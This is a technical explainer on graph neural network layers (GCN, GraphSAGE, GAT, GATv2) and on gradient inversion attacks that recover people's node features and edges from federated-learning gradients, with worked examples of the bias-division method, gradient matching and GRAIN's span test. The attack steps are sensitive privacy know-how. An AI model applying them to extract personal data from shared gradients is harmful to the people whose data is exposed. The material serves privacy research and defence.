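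The information lost by taking a mean often doesn't matter for node classification. Xu and colleagues note that when features are varied and rarely repeat, as with the words in a paper, a mean can distinguish as much as a sum. Hamilton and colleagues proved that if every node's features are distinct, a four-layer GraphSAGE can approximate the share of pairs of a node's neighbours that are connected. The proof relies on the pooling aggregator and shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them.

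Schönherr and Lutz (2025), in *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation*, compared what models can express when they combine neighbours' data by mean, maximum or sum. For graphs of any one fixed size, the mean can express conditions such as "at least a third of the neighbours are infected". This puts it between the maximum, which can express only conditions like "some neighbour is infected", and the sum, which can express "at least three are". If one model has to work for graphs of every size, the mean can express less than either, assuming smooth layers, a simple cut-off at the output and conditions that standard logic can define. It then cannot express conditions that mix "some" with "every", such as having a contact all of whose own contacts tested negative.

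An attacker who obtains node 1's neighbour mean, (1, 1), can't tell whether it came from two contacts or twenty. But if the features are whole numbers and the model doesn't sample neighbours, an exact mean can narrow down the number of contacts. For example, a value of 1/3 is possible only if that number is a multiple of three.

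## How GAT learns how much each neighbour counts

In contact tracing, a contact who has met five infected people is probably a better clue to someone's risk than one who has met none. GCN gives the two the same weight if their degrees match, and GraphSAGE averages the contacts it samples. *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) proposed a layer whose weights depend on the features of the two nodes that an edge joins. The layer adapts *attention*, which language models use to set how much each word in a text influences the others.

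### The layer

For a node i, the layer scores i itself and each of its neighbours, turns the scores into weights and takes a weighted average:

```
score:      e_ij = LeakyReLU( (h_i W , h_j W) · a )
normalise:  α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik)      (k runs over node i and its neighbours)
aggregate:  z_i  = Σ_j α_ij h_j                   (so does j)
transform:  h'_i = σ( z_i W )
```

The trainable *attention vector* a has two halves, one for the node i and one for the neighbour j. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.2. Softmax then normalises the scores into positive weights that add up to one, so the aggregate is a weighted average.

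Veličković and colleagues multiply each neighbour's vector by W before averaging. Averaging first would give the same result, because multiplying a weighted sum by a matrix gives the weighted sum of the products.

The layer uses the edges only to determine which pairs of nodes to score. Its formula does not include node degrees, which is why GAT, unlike GCN, could not recover when Park and colleagues gave all nodes the same features.

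### The three-node graph with learned weights

Let W be the identity matrix and let a be (0, 0, 1, 0), which picks out the neighbour's first feature. The scores for nodes 1, 2 and 3 are then 1, 0 and 2. Their exponentials are 2.72, 1 and 7.39, which add up to 11.11, so the weights in node 1's aggregate are about 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. The aggregate is

```
0.24 × (1, 0) + 0.09 × (0, 1) + 0.67 × (2, 1) ≈ (1.58, 0.76)
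```

GCN gave nodes 2 and 3 equal weights of 0.408. Here node 3 counts more than seven times as much as node 2.

GAT's weights also differ by direction, unlike GCN's. Node 2 has a weight of 0.09 in node 1's aggregate, but node 1 has a weight of 0.73 in node 2's, because node 2 has no other neighbours. *Reversible and irreversible bracket-based dynamics for deep graph neural networks* (2023) points out this asymmetry.

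A GAT layer usually has several *heads*, which are separate copies of the calculation. Each has its own W and a, so it can blend the same people's features in different proportions. Suppose a second head has the same W but scores by the second feature, so that a is (0, 0, 0, 1). Its weights are 0.16, 0.42 and 0.42, and its aggregate is (1.00, 0.84). A hidden layer joins the heads' outputs end to end, which here gives (1.58, 0.76, 1.00, 0.84). The last layer averages them instead, which would give (1.29, 0.80).

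On the citation networks, Veličković and colleagues used eight heads in the first layer. During training, they also applied *dropout* to the attention weights, randomly setting each one to zero with 60% probability. Each training step therefore used a random part of the neighbourhood, as in GraphSAGE, but the node's own vector was as likely to be dropped as any neighbour's. In a given head, all three of node 1's weights would be zero in about 22% of steps. Dropout stops after training, so a trained GAT uses every neighbour.

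### One ranking for every node

The learned weights are less flexible than they look, as Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, proved. If a1 and a2 are the two halves of a, the score is

```
e_ij = LeakyReLU( h_i W · a1  +  h_j W · a2 )
```

The second term depends only on the neighbour j. LeakyReLU and softmax both preserve order, so the neighbour with the larger second term gets the larger weight, whichever node i the layer is updating. If two people share two contacts, GAT must rank those contacts in the same order for both. Brody and colleagues call this *static attention*. In *dynamic attention*, the ranking can depend on i.

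The first term can change how evenly the weight is spread among the neighbours, but not their order. If all the sums in a neighbourhood are positive, the first term has no effect, because adding the same number to every score leaves softmax unchanged. If they are all negative, LeakyReLU shrinks the gaps between them to a fifth of their size. For example, a first term of −10 for node 1 would turn the scores into −1.8, −2 and −1.6, and the weights would be closer together, at 0.33, 0.27 and 0.40.

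Brody and colleagues built a problem to expose the limit of static attention. In its smallest form, two "key" nodes each hold a letter and a number, (A, 1) and (B, 2), and two "query" nodes hold only a letter, A or B. An edge joins every query to every key. The model must predict the number that goes with each query's letter. Query A therefore needs most of its weight on key A, and query B on key B, but static attention favours the same key for both.

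In tests, a one-head GAT could not fit even the training data, however many letters were used. A GAT with eight heads fitted the training data but did poorly on new graphs.

Their repair, GATv2, changes the order of the operations:

```
e_ij = LeakyReLU( (h_i , h_j) W ) · a
```

The original score applies W and then a, and two consecutive linear steps are equivalent to one. GATv2 puts LeakyReLU between them, so the score can depend on how the two nodes' features combine.

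The two-letter case shows how this helps. Let A be 1 and B be −1, and let q be the query's letter and k the key's. W can then produce the two numbers q + k and −(q + k), and a can be (1, 1). If the letters match, the two numbers are 2 and −2, which LeakyReLU turns into 2 and −0.4, and adding them gives a score of 1.6. If the letters differ, the score is 0. Leaving self-loops aside, the matching key gets 83% of the weight for either query, and multiplying a by five raises that to over 99.9%. In the experiments, a single GATv2 head scored 100% on both training and test data, even with 100 letters.

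In 2021, the original form was still the default graph attention layer in the popular libraries, so attack experiments on "GAT" from that period probably used static attention.

### What the learned weights mean for an attacker

An attacker who knows all the edges can compute GCN's weights. GAT's weights also depend on W, a and the node features, and the features may be what the attacker wants to recover. With the aggregates of all three nodes, the attacker has six equations for the six unknown features, as with GCN, but the equations are nonlinear because the weights depend on the features. Solving them may take a numerical search, and there may be more than one solution.

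The attention weights also contain information about the features. In the example, the natural logarithm of 0.665/0.090 is 2, the difference between the first features of nodes 3 and 2. Veličković and colleagues suggested that analysing the weights could make a model easier to interpret, but an organisation that publishes them for this purpose may also reveal something about people's features.

GAT's aggregates also change during training, because every update to W and a changes how much each neighbour counts. *Rethinking Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes this as a change in the graph's effective edges. A server that follows many rounds of federated learning with GAT may therefore receive information about several different weighted averages of the same people's data. In GCN, by contrast, the first-layer aggregates are the rows of ÂX, which stay the same in every training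 step, apart from dropout.

W affects a GAT layer's output through both the transformed features and the attention weights. In a GCN layer, doubling W doubles the output before σ. In the GAT example, doubling W also doubles the scores, to 2, 0 and 4. The attention weights become 0.12, 0.02 and 0.87, and the output before σ more than doubles, from (1.58, 0.76) to (3.70, 1.77). The gradient for W therefore also has two parts, which makes it harder to work backwards from than GCN's.

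A learned weight can also make a neighbour dominate a node's aggregate or contribute almost nothing to it. If node 3's first feature were 10 instead of 2, node 3 would have 99.98% of the weight in node 1's aggregate, which would reveal node 3's features, (10, 1), almost exactly. In the opposite direction along the same edge, node 1 would have a weight of only 0.0001 in node 3's aggregate, which would reveal almost nothing about node 1's features.

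The weight never reaches zero, because softmax gives every neighbour a positive share. In *When Should Graph Attention Be Sparse?*, da Costa and Modenesi (2026) replaced softmax with a function that can return exact zeros. They tested it on Roman-Empire, a graph of words from a Wikipedia article, where connected words rarely share a label. About 42% of the weights became exactly zero, but at most 0.3% of edges had a zero weight in every head, so nearly every edge could still affect the output.

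### Do trained models use this freedom?

GATs often vary their neighbours' weights less than the formula allows. Mustafa and Burkholz (2024), in *GATE*, gave the nodes of Cora random labels and wrote each node's label into its own features, so the best strategy was to ignore all neighbours. A one-layer GATv2 nearly managed this and reached 99.8% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 52.8% with two layers and 32.1% with five.

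They argue that ignoring neighbours requires a large attention vector. Training preserves a balance, set by the starting values, between the size of the attention vector and the sizes of the weight matrices on either side of it, so the attention vector cannot grow freely in a multi-layer network. Their variant, GATE, uses separate attention vectors for the node and its neighbours, and it scored at least 99.9% at all three depths.

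The weights also depend on how well the features separate groups of nodes. *Graph Attention Retrospective* (Fountoulakis, Levi and colleagues, 2022) analyses random graphs with two groups of nodes, where each group's features scatter around its own centre. If the centres are far apart compared with the scatter, attention can give much more weight to edges of one kind, either within groups or between them, but then the features alone are enough to classify the nodes. If the centres are close together, no attention mechanism can reliably tell the two kinds of edge apart, and the original GAT gives most neighbours nearly equal weights. An attacker who assumed a plain average would then be roughly right about most of the weights.

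### Accuracy in 2017 and since

Veličković and colleagues compared GAT with a GCN of the same width on the three citation networks. GAT's accuracy, the percentage of test papers it classified correctly, was 1.6 points higher on Cora and Citeseer and no higher on Pubmed. But when Luo and colleagues retuned both models in 2024, GCN was more accurate on all three networks. In 2026, da Costa and Modenesi found GAT more accurate only on Citeseer.

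| Dataset | GCN, 2017 | GAT, 2017 | GCN, 2024 | GAT, 2024 | GCN, 2026 | GAT, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 81.4 | 83.0 | 85.1 | 84.5 | 80.5 | 80.4 |
| Citeseer | 70.9 | 72.5 | 73.1 | 72.2 | 68.3 | 69.3 |
| Pubmed | 79.0 | 79.0 | 81.1 | 80.3 | 78.8 | 77.7 |

The 2017 paper's most striking result was on the protein graphs that Hamilton and colleagues had used. GAT reached an F1 score of 0.973, against 0.768 for the best GraphSAGE model that Veličković and colleagues could build. A control with GAT's architecture but equal weights for all neighbours scored 0.934, so attention accounted for about 0.04 of the 0.2 lead. The rest came from other differences, such as using whole neighbourhoods instead of samples.

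Attention helps more where a node's neighbours mostly differ from it. On the Roman-Empire dataset, da Costa and Modenesi measured accuracies of 42.9% for GCN, 56.1% for GAT and 71.0% for GATv2. Brody and colleagues found GATv2 more accurate than GAT on all 12 of their benchmarks, though GraphSAGE beat both at predicting missing edges. Veličković agreed that the citation networks may have had a single ranking of important nodes, in which case GAT's static attention is enough.

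### The three rules side by side

The table describes the basic form of each layer, with GraphSAGE's mean aggregator.

| | GCN | GraphSAGE | GAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbours' weights | Fixed by the degrees at both ends of the edge | Equal for all sampled neighbours | Learned, and dependent on both nodes' features |
| Node's own features | Blended with the neighbours', with a fixed weight | Kept apart from the neighbours' mean | Blended with the neighbours', with a learned weight |
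| Weight matrices per layer | One | Two (or one matrix with two separate blocks) | One per head, plus an attention vector |
| Randomness | None in the rule; dropout in training | Random choice of neighbours, plus any dropout | None in the rule; dropout in training, including on the weights |

Developers often add a *residual connection*, which lets a layer's input bypass the aggregation step. In the version that Luo and colleagues tested, the layer multiplies the node's own vector by an extra matrix and adds the result to the output. A GCN or GAT then has a separate matrix for the node's own features, as GraphSAGE does, so an attacker or auditor cannot tell from the model's name alone whether those features appear only mixed with the neighbours' features.

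## What gradients reveal about node features: GCN and GraphSAGE

A server that receives the gradient for one person can often use a single division to recover a layer's input, meaning the values the layer multiplies by its weights. *Inverting Gradients* (2020) proves this for fully connected layers, and Sinha and colleagues extended the result to GCN and GraphSAGE. In GCN, the recovered input is a blend of several people's features, but in GraphSAGE it includes the target's own features, unblended.

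### Dividing by the bias

The rules in the earlier sections left out the *bias* b, a trainable number that most layers add to each output before applying σ. With a bias, a layer computes

```
s  = z W + b
h' = σ( s )
```

where z is the aggregate. Raising b_i slightly raises s_i by the same amount, and raising the weight W[a,i] raises s_i by z[a] times that amount. Both changes affect the loss L only through s_i, so

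```
∂L/∂b_i     =  ∂L/∂s_i
∂L/∂W[a,i]  =  ∂L/∂s_i × z[a]
```

Dividing the second line by the first gives z[a], so dividing a column of the weight gradient by the matching entry of the bias gradient gives the aggregate. (Sinha and colleagues transpose W, so their formula uses rows.) One output with a nonzero bias gradient is enough to recover the aggregate. The choice of σ, the later layers and the loss affect only the factor that cancels.

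For node 1 of the three-node graph, with the W from the GCN example and b set to zero, the layer computes s = (1.15, −0.33). If the loss rises by 0.5 for each unit of s_1, the client sends (0.575, 0.408) as the first column of the weight gradient and 0.5 as the first bias gradient. Dividing the column by the bias gradient gives (1.15, 0.82), which is GCN's aggregate. As shown earlier, many different sets of features would produce it. The second output gives 0/0, because ReLU turns −0.33 into zero and a small change in s_2 doesn't affect the loss.

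GraphSAGE computes s = m W1 + x W2 + b, where x is the node's own vector and m is the neighbour mean. For node 1, with the same factor of 0.5, the first column of the gradient is (0.5, 0) for W2 and (0.5, 0.5) for W1. Dividing both by 0.5 gives x = (1, 0) and m = (1, 1), so the server recovers node 1's features exactly.

*Towards Eliminating Hard Label Constraints in Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2024) notes that deleting the bias prevents the division, but also shows how to recover the inputs of fully connected networks that have no bias. Deleting the bias would be a weak defence here too. Every column of the weight gradient is still a multiple of the aggregate, so the server can compute the aggregate up to one unknown factor. If some feature of node 1 is known to be always 0 or 1, a non-zero entry for that feature must represent 1, which determines the factor.

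### Where the division breaks down

*Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching* (2022) attributes the exact solution for fully connected layers to the fact that they don't share weights. A GNN layer does share them, since it applies the same W to every node. In a two-layer model, the first layer has to process the target and its neighbours, and its gradient adds up all their contributions:

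```
∂L/∂W[a,i]  =  Σ_v δ_vi z_v[a]
∂L/∂b_i     =  Σ_v δ_vi            where δ_vi = ∂L/∂s_vi
```

Wei and colleagues derive a sum of this kind for GCNs of any depth. The division then gives a weighted average of several aggregates, but the server doesn't know the weights, and they can be negative.

Suppose the example model has a second GCN layer and the loss depends only on node 1. In the first output, s is positive for all three nodes, so they contribute in proportion to their weights in node 1's second-layer aggregate, 0.333, 0.408 and 0.408. The division returns (0.98, 0.59), which isn't any single node's aggregate. In the second output, s is positive only for node 2, so ReLU removes the other two and the division returns node 2's aggregate, (0.41, 0.50). With ReLU, a wide layer may therefore expose single nodes by accident, although the server can't easily identify which outputs do so.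 A sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, never has a slope of exactly zero, so every node contributes to every output.

A batch adds more terms to the weighted average. *ARES* (2026) derives the same average for a batch of inputs to a fully connected layer. In a two-layer GNN, a batch of five target nodes with ten neighbours each puts up to 55 aggregates into every first-layer sum, one for each target and neighbour.

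The division still works at the last layer when the gradient comes from one target node, because only that node's last-layer aggregate affects the loss. In GraphSAGE, it returns the target's own first-layer representation. The server knows the weights and can undo a sigmoid, so each hidden unit gives it one linear equation in the target's features and the mean of its neighbours' features. In GCN, the division returns a blend of the first-layer representations of the target and its neighbours. GraphSAGE therefore keeps much of its disadvantage when a second layer is added.

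### Six propositions

Sinha and colleagues turned the division into six propositions about what an attacker can calculate directly. Each treats a single layer.

| | Model | Gradients the server has | What it already knows | What it recovers | Stated condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Both | One target node's | Nothing | GCN's aggregate, or GraphSAGE's neighbour mean | A non-zero bias gradient |
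| 2 | GraphSAGE | One target node's | Nothing | The target's features | A non-zero bias gradient |
| 3 | GCN | Every node's, separately | All features | Â, and so the edges | X has independent rows |
| 4 | GCN | Every node's, separately | All edges | All features | Â has independent columns |
| 5 | GraphSAGE | Every node's, separately | Nothing | All features and edges | None |
| 6 | GraphSAGE | One for the whole graph | All features | The edges | X has independent rows |

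Propositions 3 and 4 start from Z = ÂX, where Z holds every node's aggregate. The server gets Z from the divisions. If it knows either X or Â, it solves for the other.

The condition in Proposition 3 means that no person's features are a weighted sum of other people's. It always fails when a client has more people than features. It also fails in the three-node graph, where x3 = 2 × x1 + x2, so the equations alone don't determine Â. Â can still be recovered there because each edge is either present or absent. Three nodes allow only eight graphs, and only the true one gives node 1 the aggregate (1.15, 0.82). Large graphs have too many possibilities to try one by one, but an attacker can still use the constraint that each edge is present or absent.

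Proposition 5 also needs the rows of X to be linearly independent, because its proof recovers X by division and then solves for the edges as in Proposition 3.

In Proposition 6 the server has only sums over all nodes. The gradient for W2 is the sum of each node's features multiplied by its δ values, and the gradient for W1 is the same sum with the neighbour means in place of the features. A server that knows the features can solve the first sum for the δ values, use them in the second to find the neighbour means, and work out the edges from those means. GCN has only one matrix, so there is no second sum to use. The method also requires the nodes' δ values to be linearly independent, which is possible only with at least as many hidden units as nodes. Sinha and colleagues don't list this condition.

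### Gradient matching

When no formula applies, an attacker can use the basic form of gradient inversion, which adjusts made-up data until their gradient matches the real one. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) introduced this method, now known as *gradient matching*, and used it to recover images with pixel-level accuracy and text with token-level accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues used the squared distance between the two gradients. *Inverting Gradients* instead compares their directions, ignoring their lengths. Sinha and colleagues adopted the second measure and added two terms for graphs:

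```
objective  =  1 − (g · ĝ) / ( ‖g‖ ‖ĝ‖ )
              + α Σ_edges ‖ x_i/√d_i − x_j/√d_j ‖²
              + β Σ_ij A_ij²
```

Here g is the client's gradient and ĝ is the gradient of the made-up graph. The *smoothness* term is small when joined nodes have similar features, as friends in a social network often do. (The paper's formula omits the square, but without it differences in opposite directions would cancel out.) The *sparsity* term favours graphs with few edges. The multipliers are 10⁻⁹ for α and 10⁻⁷ for β, and much larger values severely weakened the attack.

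The search changes numbers gradually, but an edge is either present or absent, so the attack lets each entry of A be any number between 0 and 1 and clips it to that range after every step. At the end, it samples each edge using its entry as the probability. The attack assumes the labels are known. *Who Owns This Sample* (2025) reused the matching and both extra terms as the first stage of an attack that identifies which client owns a given node.

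### One target node

In their main experiments, Sinha and colleagues attacked two-layer models with 100 hidden units, a sigmoid activation and random, untrained weights, and averaged the results over 20 runs. Because the weights were untrained, the results apply to the first round of federated learning and may not hold in later rounds. Each search ran from a single starting point, whereas a real attacker could try many.

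In the first test, the server received only the gradient for one target node. Since it didn't know the graph, it assumed a tree in which every node had ten neighbours. The datasets were random graphs, a network of Facebook pages linked by mutual likes, a network of GitHub developers who follow each other, and the citation network Ogbn-arxiv. The GitHub features include a developer's location, employer and email address. The table gives the relative error in reconstructing the target's features.

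| Dataset | GraphSAGE, mean | GraphSAGE, lowest | GCN, mean | GCN, lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random graphs | 0.0028 | 0.0008 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Facebook | 0.0026 | 0.0006 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| GitHub | 0.0028 | 0.0009 | 1.27 | 0.18 |
| Ogbn-arxiv | 0.0044 | 0.0015 | 4.28 | 3.25 |

The attack recovered the target's features from GraphSAGE's gradients almost perfectly on every dataset, even though the server had the wrong graph. With GCN, the average error on GitHub and Ogbn-arxiv was above 1, which is worse than guessing all zeros. But the best of the 20 attacks on GitHub had an error of 0.18, close enough to expose something about that developer. The error on GitHub also fell as Sinha and colleagues made the GCN wider, so a large model may protect people less than these figures suggest.

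Neighbours' features are harder to recover from GraphSAGE because the model averages them. In a separate test on ten target nodes, the server knew how many neighbours each target had. It recovered the neighbours' features accurately for some targets, but only one neighbour's features accurately for others.

### A whole subgraph

For the other attacks, Sinha and colleagues picked a random node and tried to recover the subgraph within three edges of it. They gave the server either a separate gradient for each node or a single gradient for the whole graph. Each cell in the table gives the result for Facebook, then GitHub.

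| Gradients | Already known | Feature error, GraphSAGE | Feature error, GCN | Edge AUC, GraphSAGE | Edge AUC, GCN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One per node | Features | – | – | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.97, 0.98 |
| One per node | Edges | 0.00007, 0.00009 | 0.07, 0.09 | – | – |
| One per node | Neither | 0.002, 0.002 | 1.39, 0.58 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.97, 0.99 |
| One per graph | Features | – | – | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.93, 0.95 |
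| One per graph | Edges | 0.18, 0.15 | 0.61, 0.59 | – | – |
| One per graph | Neither | 0.58, 0.62 | 0.60, 0.61 | 0.89, 0.92 | 0.92, 0.93 |

GCN and GraphSAGE differ far more in the features they leak than in the edges. With a gradient per node and no prior knowledge, the server recovered all the features and edges from GraphSAGE. From GCN it recovered most of the edges, with a precision of 0.75 on Facebook and 0.83 on GitHub, but not the features. When the server had only one gradient for the whole graph and knew neither features nor edges, it could still recover edges from both models, but not features. GraphSAGE's separate matrix no longer helped it much, because that matrix's gradient adds up the features of every node in the graph.

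### Why edges leak from GCN when features do not

An attacker can't recover the edges from the gradient of GCN's first layer. That gradient depends on the graph only through the product ÂX, and any such product could also come from a graph without edges. For example, if the server has all three aggregates in the three-node graph, a graph with no edges in which each person's features equal their aggregate would give the same ÂX.

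The second layer rules out the graph with no edges. With the same W, the first layer turns the three aggregates into (1.15, 0), (0.41, 0.09) and (1.41, 0). In the real graph, the second layer blends these into an aggregate of (1.12, 0.04) for node 1, but with no edges node 1 would keep (1.15, 0). The server can recover node 1's true aggregate by dividing the last layer's gradients, so it can reject the false graph.

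More generally, a server that has the first-layer aggregates can compute the first-layer representations without knowing anyone's features, because it knows the weights. The second layer then mixes these known vectors using Â, since the model uses the edges in every layer but the raw features only in the first. This gives one linear equation per hidden unit for each row of Â, so 100 hidden units can determine many edges.

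Recovering the features means undoing that first mixture, which magnifies errors. In the three-node graph, the solution was x1 = 3 × (0.816 × (z2 + z3) − z1), so an error of 0.1 in z1 becomes an error of 0.3 in x1. If Â is singular, the features have no unique solution. A low feature error also requires accurate values, whereas a high AUC only requires real edges to rank above false ones.

Sinha and colleagues instead suggest that the smoothness and sparsity terms make up for the missing guarantee, but their own test gives this limited support. When the attacker knew neither the features nor the edges but had a gradient for each node, removing both terms lowered GCN's edge AUC only from 0.97 to 0.95 on Facebook and from 0.99 to 0.94 on GitHub. Precision fell further, from 0.75 to 0.65 and from 0.83 to 0.72. So the terms mostly remove false edges, and most of the information about edges is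 already in the gradient. In the same setting, plain gradient matching with the squared distance reached an AUC of only 0.68 on Facebook and 0.87 on GitHub, which suggests that the choice of distance matters more than the extra terms.

### How much depends on the readout

The results for a single graph-level gradient depend on an unusual classifier design. Sinha and colleagues joined the nodes' final vectors end to end, rather than pooling them as most graph classifiers do, and fed them to a layer with separate weights for each node's position. Dividing that layer's gradient by its bias gradient gives every node's final vector separately, whereas in a pooled model the division gives only their sum.

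When Wei and colleagues ran the same attack on pooled two-layer GCNs, it recovered almost nothing about the edges. Its AUC was between 0.52 and 0.55 on five molecule and protein datasets, where random guessing scored between 0.49 and 0.50. Their models also had 16 hidden units instead of 100, and they limited the attack to 100 search steps, so pooling may not be the only reason. Still, an AUC above 0.9 may not apply to models that pool.

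### Rank, starting points and batches

Sinha and colleagues also attacked small graphs, including two sets of molecules, without the smoothness and sparsity terms. Given the atoms' features and one GraphSAGE gradient per graph, they recovered the bonds perfectly on the FRANKENSTEIN dataset. The attack failed on MUTAG, where it got roughly a quarter of the atom pairs wrong, while answering "no bond" every time would have got only about 12% wrong. The rank condition in Proposition 6 explains the difference. A FRANKENSTEIN molecule has about 17 atoms with 780 features each, so the rows of X can be independent. A MUTAG molecule has about 18 atoms with only seven features each, so they can't be. By the same reasoning, a contact-tracing graph with a handful of features per person would be hard to recover with this calculation.

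The starting point can decide whether an attack works. For GraphSAGE on FRANKENSTEIN, when the attacker knew nothing in advance, a search that started from random numbers had a feature error of 0.66 and got 38% of the pairs wrong. Starting every entry at 0.2 instead gave a feature error of 0.01 and got every bond right. An attacker can't see these errors, but can run several searches and keep the one whose gradient fits best. With GCN, the best start got less than 1% of the pairs wrong, but the feature error never fell below 0.63.

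Averaging over a batch protects people better, at least against this attack. Sinha and colleagues tested batches only on GraphSAGE, the easier target, and these are the errors for the target nodes' features:

| Dataset | 5 nodes | 20 nodes | 50 nodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random graphs | 0.0007 | 0.008 | 0.039 |
| GitHub | 0.28 | 1.26 | 1.32 |

The paper concludes that an attacker can still recover data accurately from batches of 50, but only the random graphs clearly support this. On the GitHub data, the attack failed on average with 20 or more nodes. On the Facebook data, the lowest errors reported for batches of 20 and 50 are higher than the means, so at least one set of numbers must be wrong.

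The attack also became less accurate on larger batches of whole graphs. With the edges known, the feature error for random graphs with an average degree of 4 rose from 0.23 for five graphs to 0.82 for 20 and 1.19 for 50. Some people were still exposed, as the lowest error in batches of 20 was 0.09. Sinha and colleagues used no technique designed for batches, but such techniques exist for images, so a more determined attacker could probably do better.

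## Rebuilding a whole graph from gradients: GCN and GAT

Sinha and colleagues found that, for both GCN and GraphSAGE, gradient matching recovers little about the nodes' features when a client sends one gradient for a whole graph. GRAIN, an attack that Drencheva and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025, recovers much more from the same kind of gradient. It lists the feature vectors a node could have, tests each against the gradient, and assembles the graph from those that pass. On small graphs it often recovers every feature and edge exactly, and it succeeds more often against GAT than against GCN.

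### Testing a candidate

In GCN and GAT, W affects the loss only through the product XW, which has one row per person. The chain rule then gives the gradient G for W as

```
G = Xᵀ M,    where M = ∂L/∂(XW)
```

Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped, so each of its columns is one person's feature vector. Each column of G is a weighted sum of these vectors, and the matching column of M holds the weights, one per person. The server has G but not X or M.

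The *column span* of G is the set of all weighted sums of its columns. If no row of M is a weighted sum of the others, the span contains every person's feature vector. So the server can test a candidate vector by measuring its distance to the span. A real person's vector has distance zero, apart from rounding. The test comes from *DAGER* (2024), an attack on language models that recovered batches of up to 128 texts exactly by checking which vocabulary entries lay in the span.

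The three-node graph has too few features for this. Any pair of numbers is a weighted sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1), so every candidate would pass. Suppose each person also has two yes-or-no features and a count of contacts:

- x1 = (1, 0, 1, 0, 2)
- x2 = (0, 1, 0, 1, 1)
- x3 = (2, 1, 0, 0, 1)

If the first feature can be 0, 1 or 2, the next three 0 or 1, and the count 1 or 2, there are 48 possible people. A vector (v1, v2, v3, v4, v5) is a weighted sum of the three real ones exactly when

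```
v1 = v3 + 2 (v2 − v4)    and    v5 = 2 v3 + v2
```

Only three of the 48 candidates meet both conditions, and they are x1, x2 and x3.

*DAGER* proves that a random vector almost surely fails the test when the vectors have more entries than the layer has inputs. Real candidates are not random, so a false candidate can pass. If x1 + x2 = (1, 1, 1, 1, 3) were a possible person, the test would accept it, and later stages of the attack would have to reject it.

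### From single nodes to a graph

Each feature multiplies the number of candidates, so GRAIN builds them up one feature at a time. For a molecule, slides by Drencheva and colleagues show it testing the atom type first, then pairing each surviving type with each possible number of bonds and testing again. A shortened vector can fail the test only if it has more entries than the gradient's rank. In a graph of 20 papers whose features record whether certain words appear, the rank can be as high as 20, so the first useful test may need 21 words, which have about two million combinations. Each additional paper can double that number.

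The attack then goes through these steps:

1. It finds the single nodes whose feature vectors pass the test on the first layer's gradient.
2. To each of these nodes it attaches as many surviving nodes as its degree requires, in every possible combination. It computes the central node's first-layer representation and tests that against the second layer's gradient.
3. It extends the surviving neighbourhoods by another edge and tests again one layer up. The last test uses the first layer of the classifier.
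4. It discards any neighbourhood that has an unfinished node to which no other neighbourhood fits.
5. It joins the remaining neighbourhoods by *depth-first search*, which follows one series of choices to the end before going back to try another.

The second step works because a node's first-layer representation depends only on the node and its neighbours, and the server knows the weights. In the example, node 1 has two contacts, and the attack can choose them from three feature vectors in six ways, allowing repeats. Nodes 2 and 3 have one contact each, so each has three options. That makes 12 neighbourhoods to test, of which three are real.

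During the search, GRAIN also tries merging nodes that have equal features, because it could not form rings otherwise. When every node has as many neighbours as its degree requires, GRAIN computes the gradient that the finished graph would produce under each possible label. The search ends if one of these gradients exactly matches the observed one. If no graph gives an exact match, GRAIN returns the one whose gradient came closest.

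Drencheva and colleagues assume that the server knows what each feature means and which values it can take. A server usually needs this information to make clients encode their data the same way. All features must be discrete, and the graph must have fewer nodes than the layers have dimensions. They also assume that each node's degree is one of its features, as in the example. They did not test the attack on clients that take several training steps before reporting to the server.

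### When the edges hide a person

In a GCN, M is the product ÂΔ, where Δ holds the derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs before σ, one row per node. Multiplying by the adjacency matrix Â mixes the rows of Δ. If Â is singular, the rows of M are linearly dependent, no matter how many hidden units the layer has.

If nodes 2 and 3 become contacts, everyone has two contacts, so the last entry of x2 and x3 becomes 2, and every entry of Â is 1/3. All three rows of M are then equal, and every column of G is a multiple of the mean feature vector, (1, 0.67, 0.33, 0.33, 2). None of the 48 candidates is a multiple of this vector, so the test rejects them all, including the three real people, who could all be recovered with the original graph.

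Drencheva and colleagues prove that, if the rows of Δ are independent, a node's features pass the test exactly when its row of Â is not a weighted sum of the other rows. So when Â is singular, some people's features can pass while others' fail. Suppose node 1 in the triangle also meets a fourth person. Nodes 2 and 3 still have the same contacts, so their rows of Â are equal and both fail the test. Nodes 1 and 4 pass. The span also contains the sum x2 + x3, so an attacker could test sums of pairs, but the list to test would be much longer.

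Drencheva and colleagues found that small random graphs and small molecules often have a singular Â, and that the share of nodes that pass grows with the size of the graph. But even one hidden pair prevents an exact reconstruction, because the attack cannot attach a node it never found.

GraphSAGE lacks this protection. The gradient of W2, its matrix for a node's own features, is XᵀΔ, with no adjacency matrix between Xᵀ and Δ. The same test would find all three people in the triangle if the rows of Δ are independent. Drencheva and colleagues attacked only GCN and GAT.

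### Why GAT hides less

For GAT, Drencheva and colleagues found in experiments that M almost always has independent rows, so the test accepts every real node. The derivation below is not theirs. It uses only the chain rule and partly explains their finding.

Take one head, and let y_v be person v's row of XW. The layer's output before σ is s_i = Σ_j α_ij y_j, and δ_i is the derivative of the loss with respect to it. Let r_ij be the slope of LeakyReLU at the score for i and j, which is 1 or 0.2, and let a1 and a2 be the two halves of the attention vector. Row v of M is then

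```
M_v  =  Σ_i α_iv δ_i  +  ( Σ_i c_iv ) a2  +  ( Σ_j c_vj ) a1

where   c_ij = r_ij α_ij (y_j − s_i) · δ_i
```

Here i runs over the nodes that give v a weight, and j over the nodes that v gives a weight, both including v itself. The first term corresponds to GCN's full gradient, with learned weights in place of the fixed ones. The second arises because changing v's features changes how much weight other nodes give v, and the third because it changes how v divides its weight among the nodes j.

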